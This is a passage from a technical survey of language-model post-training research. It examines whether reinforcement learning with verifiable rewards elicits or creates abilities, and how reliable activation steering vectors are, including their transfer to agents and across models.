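The effect of an opening therefore depends more on what followed it in the training data than on its ordinary meaning. Olmo's base model had already been through mid-training, so RLVR may partly be bringing out habits that developers trained into it at that stage. A model that already has strong habits of this kind may also improve for reasons unrelated to the reward, and some models improve even with random rewards.

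The studies differ on how much of the gain an opening can account for. Wang's openings matched RLVR in several tests, while the opening "Alright" recovered only 35% of the gain in Zhang's study. The studies used different models, training problems and length limits, and a trained model that has improved less is easier to match. Wang and colleagues also found no effective opening for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights.

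### Better answers or better formatting?

A model can also score higher by presenting its answers in the form the checking program accepts. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues tried to distinguish this from better reasoning by examining the model's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a paragraph break. Because they trained one dictionary on the base model and all its RLVR checkpoints together, they could follow the same features throughout training.

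In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the features that grew most responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas. About 86% of the growth came in the first 50 steps. Over the main run, the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. The share with the right number, regardless of format, rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Adding the growing features to the base model's activations produced similar improvements on both measures.

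The team then tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model built for maths, on 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong when it always chose its most likely token but got right after RLVR. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29. But these problems were not very hard for it, since it solved them on 23.5% of single attempts and solved 78% of them within eight attempts. The test shows that RLVR made the model more dependable on problems it could already solve some of the time, but gives little evidence about problems that the base model almost never solves.

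Prompting with worked examples seems to be a good substitute for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only when the problems are easy enough. On GSM8K, worked examples raised a base model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% that RLVR achieved without them. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to only 45.2%, while RLVR reached 61.4%.

The main run had seemed to level off, but Du, Tang and colleagues found that this was because its schedule kept shrinking the updates. They restarted the run with a constant step size and trained for another 2,000 steps. Nearly all answers then had the right format, and the score that ignores format reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model. Formatting cannot explain that gain, but chance might explain part of it, since the error margins published for the main run imply a test of only about 120 questions.

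They also found a set of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Switching these off cut its GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%, but adding them to the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points RLVR had gained in that comparison. The features stay active throughout the trained model's answers but fade during the base model's. As with borrowed tokens, the benefit seems to depend on what the trained model does at each step, which a fixed addition cannot copy.

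A higher single-attempt score does not prove that the model has a new ability, because the base model might also solve the newly solved problems if it had many attempts. The team did not report whether it could. A stronger test would use tasks that the base model fails almost every time, and some researchers report that longer training does let a model solve more of these tasks.

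## When does further training create an ability the model lacked?

A language model gives every possible token some probability, so in principle it could write a correct solution to any problem. Repeated failure therefore cannot prove that a model completely lacks an ability. If a model fails all n attempts at a problem, this suggests only that its true success rate is below about 3/n, which is 2.3% after 128 failures and 0.3% after 1,000.

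In practice, a model has an ability if it can do the task within a stated number of attempts. A success rate of one in a billion is too low for anyone to use, and RLVR would never produce a correct attempt to reinforce. Training elicits an ability if it makes the model more reliable at a task it could already do within the stated number of attempts, and creates one if the model can do the task within that number only after training.

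### What can the base model reach?

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, build on this idea. They start from a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards right answers but penalises the model for moving away from the base model. If training finds the best possible trade-off, the new probability of answer y to question x is

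$$q(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where p₀ is the base model's probability, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If β is 0.2, that factor is about 148. A model that solved a problem 1% of the time would then solve it 60% of the time, but one that solved it once in a million attempts would reach only 0.015%.

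Li and Liu distinguish four situations:

| Situation | Base model before training | Example | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Already does the task fairly reliably | Keeping to a familiar format | Makes the behaviour steadier |
| Tail reweighting | Succeeds rarely, but often enough to show up in repeated attempts | A maths solution that appears once in 100 attempts | Makes the rare success common |
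| Barrier-crossing discovery | Almost never gets through the intermediate steps | A long task with software tools | Can create the ability, with help such as search or rewards for partial progress |
| Unsupported | Has nothing to build on | The meaning of an invented function name | Fails unless someone adds new information |

The boundaries depend on how many attempts someone can make. Li and Liu present their scheme as a way to diagnose claims and don't offer a single method for measuring where a task falls.

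The formula also treats each question separately, so it doesn't account for what a model gains from training on other problems, such as practice at individual steps. And some developers leave out the penalty, as the next two studies did.

### Five steps in a row

Suppose a task needs five steps and the model gets each one right half the time. If errors are independent, it completes the whole task about 3% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds 59% of the time. Making each step less than twice as reliable therefore makes success on the whole task about 19 times as likely.

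Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that this is how RLVR creates abilities. In their example, accuracy per step rises from 30% to 70%, which takes a five-step task from 0.24% to 17%. They count a task as beyond a model if 128 attempts all fail, and as solvable if at least one attempt in eight succeeds. (A model with a 0.24% success rate would still get lucky at least once in 128 attempts about 27% of the time.)

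They tested the idea on four unusual kinds of algebra. In one, each element is a string of three letters, and two elements are combined by adding the letters in each position, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z. For example, ACZ combined with BBC gives BDB. The others used journeys along a number line written in code, knitting instructions that can cancel each other, and moves of a Rubik's cube. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models for 100 steps on problems with a single operation, then tested them on 800 problems that needed two to five operations.

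Of the tasks that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, training made 22.6% solvable, with an average success rate of about 60%. That change is far too large to be luck. Success on whole tasks also correlated with the product of the accuracies on the individual steps, at between 0.69 and 0.96. But the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had already mastered. RLVR maximises the average reward, so it can weaken one skill in exchange for larger gains elsewhere.

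Some of the improvement may have come from learning the notation and the answer format rather than from better reasoning. Only an exact answer in the required box counted, and the models initially scored near zero on the single-operation training problems.

When training makes a model more reliable at steps it could already sometimes do, the model may become able to complete a whole task that it previously failed in 128 attempts. This is a new skill if one counts whole tasks, as a user who needs the task done would, but not if one counts individual steps. The two descriptions are compatible, and much of the dispute over whether training creates abilities or elicits existing ones is a choice between them.

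Multiplying the step accuracies assumes that a model that can do each step will carry out all the steps in order, and whether it does is a factual question.

### Can a model combine skills it has practised separately?

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found a case where it could not. They gave meaningless names, such as func_16, to 25 functions that alter a string of text. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string, so applying both to "aabc" gives "cba". They had a Llama model with 8 billion weights solve single-function problems with the definitions in the prompt, then fine-tuned it on its correct answers with the definitions removed, so that it had to remember what each name meant.

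The next stage was reinforcement learning using only the functions' names. After training on single functions, the model solved about 90% of single-function problems. Multiplying that rate for each function would give about 81% on problems with two functions and 73% on those with three, but the model solved fewer than 25% of the two-function problems and almost none of the longer ones.

Training on pairs of functions worked much better. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems, although the model had never trained on more than two functions at once. The test problems also used functions that the researchers had kept out of the reinforcement learning. Combining steps still got harder as problems used more functions. The model trained only on pairs solved 64% of two-function problems, which is equivalent to 80% accuracy on each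 function. At that rate it would have solved 51% of three-function problems, but it solved 27%.

The advantage grew with more attempts. On five-function problems, training on a mixture of single functions and pairs put the model about 4 percentage points ahead with one attempt and about 25 points ahead with 1,024. Yue, Chen and colleagues found the opposite on ordinary maths problems, where the base model caught up as attempts increased.

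The kind of mistake changed too. Before training on pairs, the model ignored the combination in more than half of its answers to three-function problems, for instance by applying only one function. After training, it never did this, and most of its mistakes came from applying a single function wrongly.

Practice on single steps carried over in the other study but not in Yuan's, possibly because a chain of similar operations looks like ordinary arithmetic, which models can already work through. Yuan's model, by contrast, had just been fine-tuned on about 116,000 answers that each involved one function, which may have trained it to use only one function per answer.

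Other studies mostly favour training on combinations of skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate maths skills often brought accuracy on those skills above 69%, but the models rarely solved problems that needed two of them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

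*Select and Improve* (2026) found a stricter limit, using chains of small algebra problems in which each result feeds into the next. If the fine-tuning data had included two-part chains, reinforcement learning improved performance on chains of three to five parts. Without them, it brought no improvement, even though the model could do the separate parts. Reinforcement learning did help Yuan's model, even though its fine-tuning data contained no combinations. That model could already solve many two-function problems if it had enough attempts, perhaps because its pretraining included code with nested functions, so reinforcement learning had some correct solutions to reinforce.

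The ability to combine steps can carry over to another task. Yuan's team also tested Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18. A model fine-tuned on the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on combinations of string functions, it solved 35%, without any reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model that had the same string training but had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

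### Fixing the model's knowledge in advance

Nobody knows exactly what data a commercial base model was pretrained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models with 100 million weights from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. They controlled how many arithmetic operations each problem needed and what it was about, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was also correct, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

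In the main experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, the trained models did better than the base model with one attempt but not with 128, whichever range they had trained on. The base model could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations. Training on these raised the share of problems solved within 128 attempts, even for problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. The largest gain from well-chosen training problems was 42 percentage points.

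This could explain why studies disagree. Many standard maths and programming tests resemble material from pretraining, so a base model given enough attempts has little left to gain from further training. Artificial tasks leave more room for improvement.

A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data covered a particular subject. When the share was 0% or 0.1%, later reinforcement learning on that subject failed. When it was 1%, all of it simple two-operation problems, reinforcement learning succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The 1% figure may not apply to other models, since 1% of 10 billion tokens is still 100 million. The team also found that, with the same total computation, mid-training on suitable problems followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

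In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) studied what a model learns when it succeeds in this way. They pretrained a transformer on chains of simple rules for rewriting strings of symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final results. The model first got better at applying the individual rules. Later it began to merge them, replacing several consecutive rewrites with one valid shortcut or doing two independent rewrites at once. It then reused these shortcuts on other problems.

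How pretraining had organised the simple rules affected whether shortcuts appeared. The main finding also held for a real language model, Qwen3-4B, when it simplified logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, it found compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. It could also use its shortcuts with new variables. This is stronger evidence that training created an ability than if the model had only carried out each step more reliably, because it had combined several steps into a procedure that it hardly ever used before.

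### Do longer runs add more?

A short training run may end before any new ability appears if the model strengthens the component skills first and combines them later. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of tasks including maths, programming and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. The gains tended to be largest where the starting model was weakest.

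The ProRL team also periodically reset the reference point for the penalty, so that the model could keep moving away from where it began. Li and Liu's formula suggests why this could matter. With β at 0.2, one round of training multiplies the odds of a right answer by 148, and a second round starting from the new model would multiply them by 148 again, raising a one-in-a-million chance of success to about one in 46.

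Longer training alone is not enough to create a new ability. In the 450-step run by Yue, Chen and colleagues, the model failed to solve more problems as training continued, even with many attempts at each. ProRL's mixture of tasks, resets and length may all have contributed to its result, and its starting model had already learned from a much stronger model's solutions.

### Thirteen features that appear during training

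Researchers can also look for something new in the model's activations. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) followed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B through 58 steps of RLVR with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Du, Tang and colleagues used. It scored each of the autoencoder's features by how strongly the feature responded to words associated with reasoning. Thirteen features scored near zero at the first few checkpoints and clearly above zero by the end. The paper concludes that RLVR had built new reasoning behaviour.

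That conclusion goes further than the evidence. One of the 13 features responds to the phrase "The final answer is", another to "we can write", and a third to openings such as "Identify the condition". These are stock phrases in written solutions, and a base model made for maths probably uses them already. The researchers also trained the autoencoder only on the final checkpoint, so it was bound to describe that checkpoint best. The base model might represent the same ideas in a way that this autoencoder misses.

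*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) avoided this problem by using one shared dictionary of features for a base model, a version trained by supervised fine-tuning and a version trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning produced far fewer new features than supervised fine-tuning did, and mostly changed how strongly the model used existing ones. But a model could gain a new ability without new features, for example by learning to apply two functions in sequence using features it already had.

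### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a student model trains on solutions written by another model, usually a stronger one. Training raises the probability of each token in those solutions, so the student does not have to generate a correct answer first. If the student gives the next token in a solution a probability of one in a million, the loss on that token is 13.8 and training raises its probability. In RLVR, the model would almost never sample that token.

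Yue, Chen and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Unlike their models trained by RLVR, it still outperformed its base model when both had many attempts. The simplest explanation is that DeepSeek-R1's solutions contained ways of reasoning that the smaller model rarely or never produced by itself.

The benefit of fine-tuning depends on where the solutions come from. Yuan's team repeatedly fine-tuned a copy of their model on its own correct answers to two-function problems, with fresh answers each round. It reached only 15% on new two-function problems and never more than 2.6% on three-function problems. But the same kind of fine-tuning had taught the model what the function names meant, because the answers there came from a model that could see the definitions. As Li and Liu point out, a comparison between supervised fine-tuning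 and reinforcement learning means little unless it specifies who or what produced the training examples.

### Where the two sides agree

Researchers who think RLVR elicits existing abilities and those who think it creates new ones broadly agree on when it can work. The model must already succeed occasionally, either on the task itself or on simpler tasks that share parts with it. The training problems should be near the limit of the model's ability, and training must last long enough for the model to learn to combine what it knows. If the model has no useful starting point, it needs new information from examples, tools or a stronger model.

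The study that found the 13 features also measured the effect of problem difficulty. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 30.9% on five maths tests. Training on problems it had solved in some but not all of eight attempts raised this to 38.1%. Training on problems it had failed in all eight attempts raised it only to 31.9%. Training on the full set gave 37.6% in one comparison and 36.7% in another, so leaving out the easy and hard problems may not matter much.

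Training on a rare success on a hard problem can make a model worse. On one geometry problem, the model sometimes wrote the right answer, 40, without any working. When the researchers trained it on that problem alone, its average answer shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its score on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%.

The researchers rewrote some hard problems to make them useful for training. They gave the model the answer and asked it to work out one of the numbers in the original question, which it managed more often than solving the original. Training on these versions brought the average score to 36.9%.

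Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend choosing problems that a model fails on one attempt but solves within several, and repeating the selection as the model improves. Problems that were too hard at the start can become suitable for training later. So even if a base model fails a problem in hundreds of attempts, it may still learn to solve that problem over many rounds of this training.

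## How reliably can a model be steered through its activations?

A developer can add a steering vector to a model's activations while it runs, instead of training it further. This takes little data, and the developer can strengthen, weaken or remove the vector at any time. But a vector that works on one question may have the opposite effect on another.

### Building a steering vector

The standard recipe is contrastive activation addition (CAA). Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, illustrates it with myopia, a preference for small rewards now over larger ones later. A prompt offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, as options A and B. The researcher makes two copies of the prompt, one ending with the myopic answer and one with the patient answer. The model processes both, and the researcher records the activations at the answer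 token in one layer. The steering vector v is the average difference over many such pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $a_i^{+}$ is the list of activations for the answer that shows the behaviour, and $a_i^{-}$ is the list for the answer that does not. Subtracting the mean of the $a_i^{-}$ from the mean of the $a_i^{+}$ gives the same result. While the model generates text, software adds λv to the activations at the chosen layer, where λ sets the strength. A negative λ pushes the model away from the behaviour.

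Averaging should cancel what is specific to each question and leave what the pairs share. Researchers also randomise which letter stands for the myopic answer, because otherwise the vector might partly represent "B rather than A". Braun used 250 pairs per behaviour and layer 13 of the 32 layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat, though about 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector on most behaviours.

### When the examples cancel out

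Suppose each list of activations had only two numbers, and the researcher had only two pairs of examples:

| | First difference | Second difference | Average (v) | Length of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples agree | (4, 1) | (4, −1) | (4, 0) | 4 |
| Examples conflict | (4, 1) | (−4, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

All four differences have the same length, about 4.1. In the first row, v is close to both differences, so adding it takes either example most of the way from one answer to the other. In the second row, the large parts cancel, leaving v with only the small part that the examples share. A larger λ doesn't fix this because it only pushes further in a direction that has little to do with either example.

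Steering can also push some examples the wrong way. If the activation differences for three examples are (4, 1), (4, −1) and (−4, 0), their average is about (1.3, 0), which points in the opposite direction from the third.

Braun measured this cancellation by dividing the average length of the individual differences by the length of v. The ratio is 1 if all the differences point the same way. It is 1.03 in the first row of the table and 4.1 in the second. In Llama-2-7B-Chat it was around 2 for the behaviours easiest to steer and above 4 for the hardest, so the differences cancelled a good deal even in the best cases.

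### Effects that vary and reverse

Early studies of steering vectors mostly reported average effects. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined the effects on individual inputs. They tested contrastive activation addition (CAA) on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, using 40 multiple-choice datasets, mostly about a model's personality or opinions.

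The study measured how much the model favoured the target answer by subtracting the other answer's logit from the target's. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Raising this difference by 1 multiplies the odds of the target answer by about 2.7. "Steerability" is the slope of a line fitted to the difference as λ goes from −1.5 to 1.5.

Steerability varied widely between inputs on every dataset. On several datasets, the steering vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs. Some of the variation depended on whether the target answer was A or B, or Yes or No, even though the training examples were balanced. The preferred letter differed between datasets, so no single correction would remove the bias.

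The same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, though this conclusion is tentative because it rests on only two models.

Braun found similar problems on 36 of these datasets. Steering made the target answer less likely on about a third of test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. On the six most steerable datasets, the average effect was between 2.1 and 3.2 logits, which multiplies the odds of the target answer by roughly 8 to 23. Even on these six, steering made the target answer less likely on about 10% to 22% of questions.

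### Predicting which vectors will work

For each dataset, Braun measured how closely the training examples agreed by averaging the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and v. This similarity is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Datasets with higher average similarity had larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

The link with effect size may partly reflect the length of v, because conflicting examples produce a short vector, which gives a smaller push at the same λ. But length alone cannot explain the reversals, since a smaller push in the same direction should not change which way an answer moves.

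The second predictor is how well the two sets of activations separate. When Braun projected them onto the line through their means, they formed two distinct clusters for easily steered behaviours but overlapped for the hardest to steer.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested both predictors on six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion weights. They used 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

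$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\text{Var}(a^{+}) + \text{Var}(a^{-})}$$

The signal-to-noise ratio divides the squared distance between the two sets' means by the sum of the spreads within each set. Across all models, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which corresponds to about 58% of the variation. Within single models, the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. Agreement between examples correlated nearly as strongly, at 0.63 to 0.82. Controlling for the dataset or the layer lowered the ratio's overall correlation only to 0.74, although controlling for the dataset lowered the rank correlation to 0.56.

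Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the behaviour, to see why separation matters. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely v matched that direction. Good separation plausibly matters because it shows that the averaging has found the right direction. But they point out that their evidence is correlational and that they tested only multiple-choice answers.

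In one experiment, Braun built steering vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, some of which added instructions or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. These additions made the activation differences agree much more, probably because every pair then contained the same instruction. Yet no kind of prompt clearly produced better steering than the others, and steering still moved the model the wrong way on between 29% and 43% of test questions. This suggests that a developer can use agreement as a warning sign when comparing behaviours under one kind of prompt, but that changing the prompts to raise agreement may not improve steering.

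### Is prompting better?

A developer can simply ask a model for the behaviour they want. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in the versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. The model had to work the concept into its answers to ordinary requests. Another language model gave each answer separate marks of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, addressing the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a 0 for any of them makes the overall score 0.

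In Wu et al.'s comparison of steering methods, prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Steering with the difference between two mean activations, as in contrastive activation addition (CAA), did badly, even though the team tried 14 strengths and picked the best for each concept. Increasing the strength always made answers less relevant to the request.

The poor result may partly reflect the training data. GPT-4o mini wrote the examples that contained the concept, while Gemma wrote those that did not, so the difference between the two sets' mean activations may include differences in the two models' writing styles. The examples also weren't matched pairs.

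Detecting a concept was much easier than producing it. The same difference of means ranked a text with the concept above one without it about 94% of the time. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, did this equally well, but its direction scored only 0.10 for steering. A direction that separates the texts well may therefore fail to steer the model.

In May 2026, a trained form of activation steering overtook prompting on the same benchmark. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, started by measuring what a prompt does to the activations. They ran the same answer through the model with and without the steering instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas CAA adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore trained a replacement that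 sets its own strength at each token:

$$h' = h + \alpha \,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\, z$$

Here h is the list of activations at one token, z is the steering direction, and α is the overall strength. The learned values w and b determine how strongly to push at that token. The best version does this at every layer and is trained to minimise the gap between its activations and those the prompt produces.

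| Method | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 0.18 | 0.32 | Wu and colleagues |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.60 | Wu and colleagues |
| Best fine-tuning method | 0.72 | 0.78 | Wu and colleagues |
| Prompting | 0.73 | 1.08 | Wu and colleagues |
| Trained vectors, same strength at every token, all layers | 0.78 | 1.05 | Heyman and Vandeputte |
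| Trained vectors, strength set for each token, all layers | 0.87 | 1.12 | Heyman and Vandeputte |

Most of the improvement over the difference of means came from training the vectors and using them at every layer. Setting the strength for each token added less, but enough to beat prompting on the larger model. On the smaller model, steering also beat prompting, but the answers were noticeably less relevant.

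Scores from different studies should be compared with care. LoRA scored 0.64 on the smaller model in the original study but 0.91 in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), where a simpler trained shift of the activations scored 0.87. Methods that scored badly at first may have needed better tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue this in *Steering LLMs?* about sparse autoencoders, whose features scored poorly in AxBench. When they used supervision to select and label the features, the scores came close to LoRA's original score, which is still below the score for prompting.

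The benchmark is also narrow. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) notes that its concepts are often very specific and do not cover behaviour systematically. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) adds that the benchmark's only checks for side effects are fluency and whether the model still follows the request. A vector could make a model worse at arithmetic, for example, without affecting the benchmark score.

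On other tests, the ranking of methods depends on the task. Heyman and Vandeputte also steered models towards personality traits such as sycophancy, comparing methods at equal coherence. On Qwen2.5-7B, the difference of means scored 35 out of 100, prompting 72 and their own method 84. Prompting did better on some formatting instructions, of which Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights followed 86% when prompted but at most 72% with activation steering alone. Some of these instructions include a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single direction for "use sections" cannot represent.

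Adding a trained vector at one layer while also prompting worked better than prompting alone. It raised the larger Gemma's score on those instructions from 86% to 93% and the smaller one's from 67% to 83%, though the smaller model's answers became somewhat less coherent.

### New prompts, tasks and datasets

A steering vector is more useful if it still works when the prompt changes. Tan and colleagues built vectors with ordinary prompts, then tested them with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer with the ordinary prompts were usually easy to steer with the changed ones, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the effects were weaker on average. Vectors carried over somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, which is a drawback for developers who want a model to do something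 it does not normally do.

Vectors can also carry over between tasks. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) gave models worked examples in English followed by a question in another language. For each language, they built a vector from the average difference between the model's activations on texts in that language and on the same texts in English. In most cases, they added this vector to the activations of the English examples. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy across 12 languages from 61.0% to 65.9% on MGSM, a set of school maths problems.

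They then swapped vectors between tasks on Qwen2.5-7B. Vectors built from XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, raised the model's MGSM score from 73.6% to 77.0%, slightly more than MGSM's own vectors did (76.5%). On XNLI, MGSM vectors matched XNLI's own, with both scoring just under 76%. Matching them is a modest result, because XNLI's own vectors had improved the score by less than a point in the main experiment. Transfers involving a third dataset, MSVAMP, were more variable.

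Vectors from a different maths dataset raised the MGSM score from 63.5% to 65.9%. Vectors built from MGSM itself raised it to 67.9%, so those from the other dataset achieved only about 55% of that gain.

When Kirtane and Huang steered Llama with random vectors of the same length, choosing the layer and strength in the same way, the average MGSM score rose from 61.0% to 62.4%, which is 29% of the gain from the correct language's vector. The vector of the most similar language achieved 53% of that gain, and the vector of the least similar language achieved 22%. So if a study reports that 30% of a steering effect carried over, a random vector might have done as well.

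### From chat to agents

Developers usually calibrate steering vectors in short chats, but many models now work as agents, taking several steps and using software tools. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, tested whether the calibration still holds. Pinto built vectors from chat prompts and applied them at a range of strengths, or doses, both in chat and in an agent set-up with dummy tools. The main measure was the dose at which steering reached half its full effect:

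| Model | Half-effect dose in chat | Half-effect dose as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 |

Doses can be compared only within a row, because each model has its own scale. Llama needed a dose about 21% higher as an agent than in chat, while Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma needed doses almost 40% lower. The smallest model showed no clear change. The vectors still worked in the agent set-up, but a dose chosen in chat could be too weak for one model and too strong for another.

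Researchers usually report transfer as a single ratio, the effect in the new setting divided by the effect in the old one. Pinto found that this ratio depends heavily on the dose. For Llama it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11, so the same vector could appear to lose nearly all its effect in the agent set-up or to have a slightly larger one. In all five cases where Pinto could calculate the ratio across doses, it was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others.

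A simple model shows how a fixed change in the required dose can produce very different ratios. Suppose the effect of a dose d follows the S-shaped curve

$$E(d) = \frac{1}{1 + (m/d)^6}$$

where m is the half-effect dose, and suppose m is 4.84 in chat and 5.85 for the agent, as it was for Llama:

| Dose | Effect in chat | Effect as an agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 2% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 55% | 28% | 0.51 |
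| 9 | 98% | 93% | 0.95 |

The exponent of 6 is only an illustration, and Pinto's measured curves differ in shape as well as position. But at high doses both curves are near their maximum, so their ratio is close to 1 even if they differ at lower doses. At a high dose, Pinto measured ratios of 1.00 for Llama and 1.04 for Qwen2.5-7B, although one model needed more steering as an agent and the other needed less.

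A transfer figure also depends on what the vector's effect is compared with. Tan and colleagues divide a vector's effect in a new setting by the effect of a vector built for that setting, while Pinto divides it by the same vector's effect in the old setting. If a behaviour is hard to steer by any means when the model acts as an agent, a vector could score well on the first measure and badly on the second. Averages can also hide reversals, since a transfer of 80% could mean that every input responds at 80% strength, or that 90% of inputs respond fully and 10% move just as far in the wrong direction.

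Pinto, an independent researcher, worked alone and tested a few small open models. Only Llama clearly needed more steering as an agent, and the interval for that shift includes zero under a stricter rule for excluding high doses. The evidence that the ratio changes with dose is stronger, because it does not depend on Llama.

Pinto excluded another result, for OLMo-2-7B, because the agent's output became incoherent as the dose increased. At a dose of 30, the measured effect was almost complete, but only 23% of the outputs were coherent. Someone who checked only the effect at that dose would have concluded that the vector worked almost perfectly. At a dose of 43, the effect had vanished and about 1% of the outputs were coherent.

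## Can a steering direction found in one model be used in another?

A steering vector moved from chat to an agent stays in the same network, but a developer may also want its effect in a newer or larger model. Copying the vector's numbers across does not work. For example, Instella-MoE represents each token with 2,048 numbers, so a developer cannot add one of its vectors to the activations of a model that uses 4,096.

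Matching widths would not be enough either, because each model uses its own arbitrary internal coordinates, as Murphy and Brostow (2026) point out in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. Rotating all the activations at one layer and building the reverse rotation into the later layers would leave the model's answers unchanged, but its old steering vectors would no longer point the right way. There is no reason to expect two separately trained models to use the same coordinates.

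### Fitting a map between two models

Researchers get round this by running both models on the same texts and working out how one model's activations correspond to the other's. Each text gives a pair of lists, one from a chosen layer of the source model and one from the target. Let the rows of X be the source lists and the rows of Y the target lists, after subtracting each model's average. The usual method, ridge regression, then gives

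$$W = (X^\top X + \gamma I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

W is a table of numbers that turns a source list into a prediction of the target list, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a penalty that keeps the entries of W small. A steering vector v from the source model becomes vW in the target model. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so the averages cancel.

Suppose the source model has two activations and the target has three, and the map turns (1, 0) into (0, 2, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0, 1). The vector (3, 4) then becomes 3 × (0, 2, 0) + 4 × (1, 0, 1) = (4, 6, 4).

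A steering direction found in one model can be used in another only if a single linear map relates the two models' activations reasonably well. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) suggest that such a map may exist because models with the same tokenizer and training data learn the same underlying features, and each model's activations are a different linear transformation of them. There is some support for this within model families. *Wiring Beats Blending* (2026) reports that a linear map between two sizes of Pythia predicted activations with an R² of 0.84, although the models' weights matched only weakly. An R² of 1 is perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

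### A mixed record

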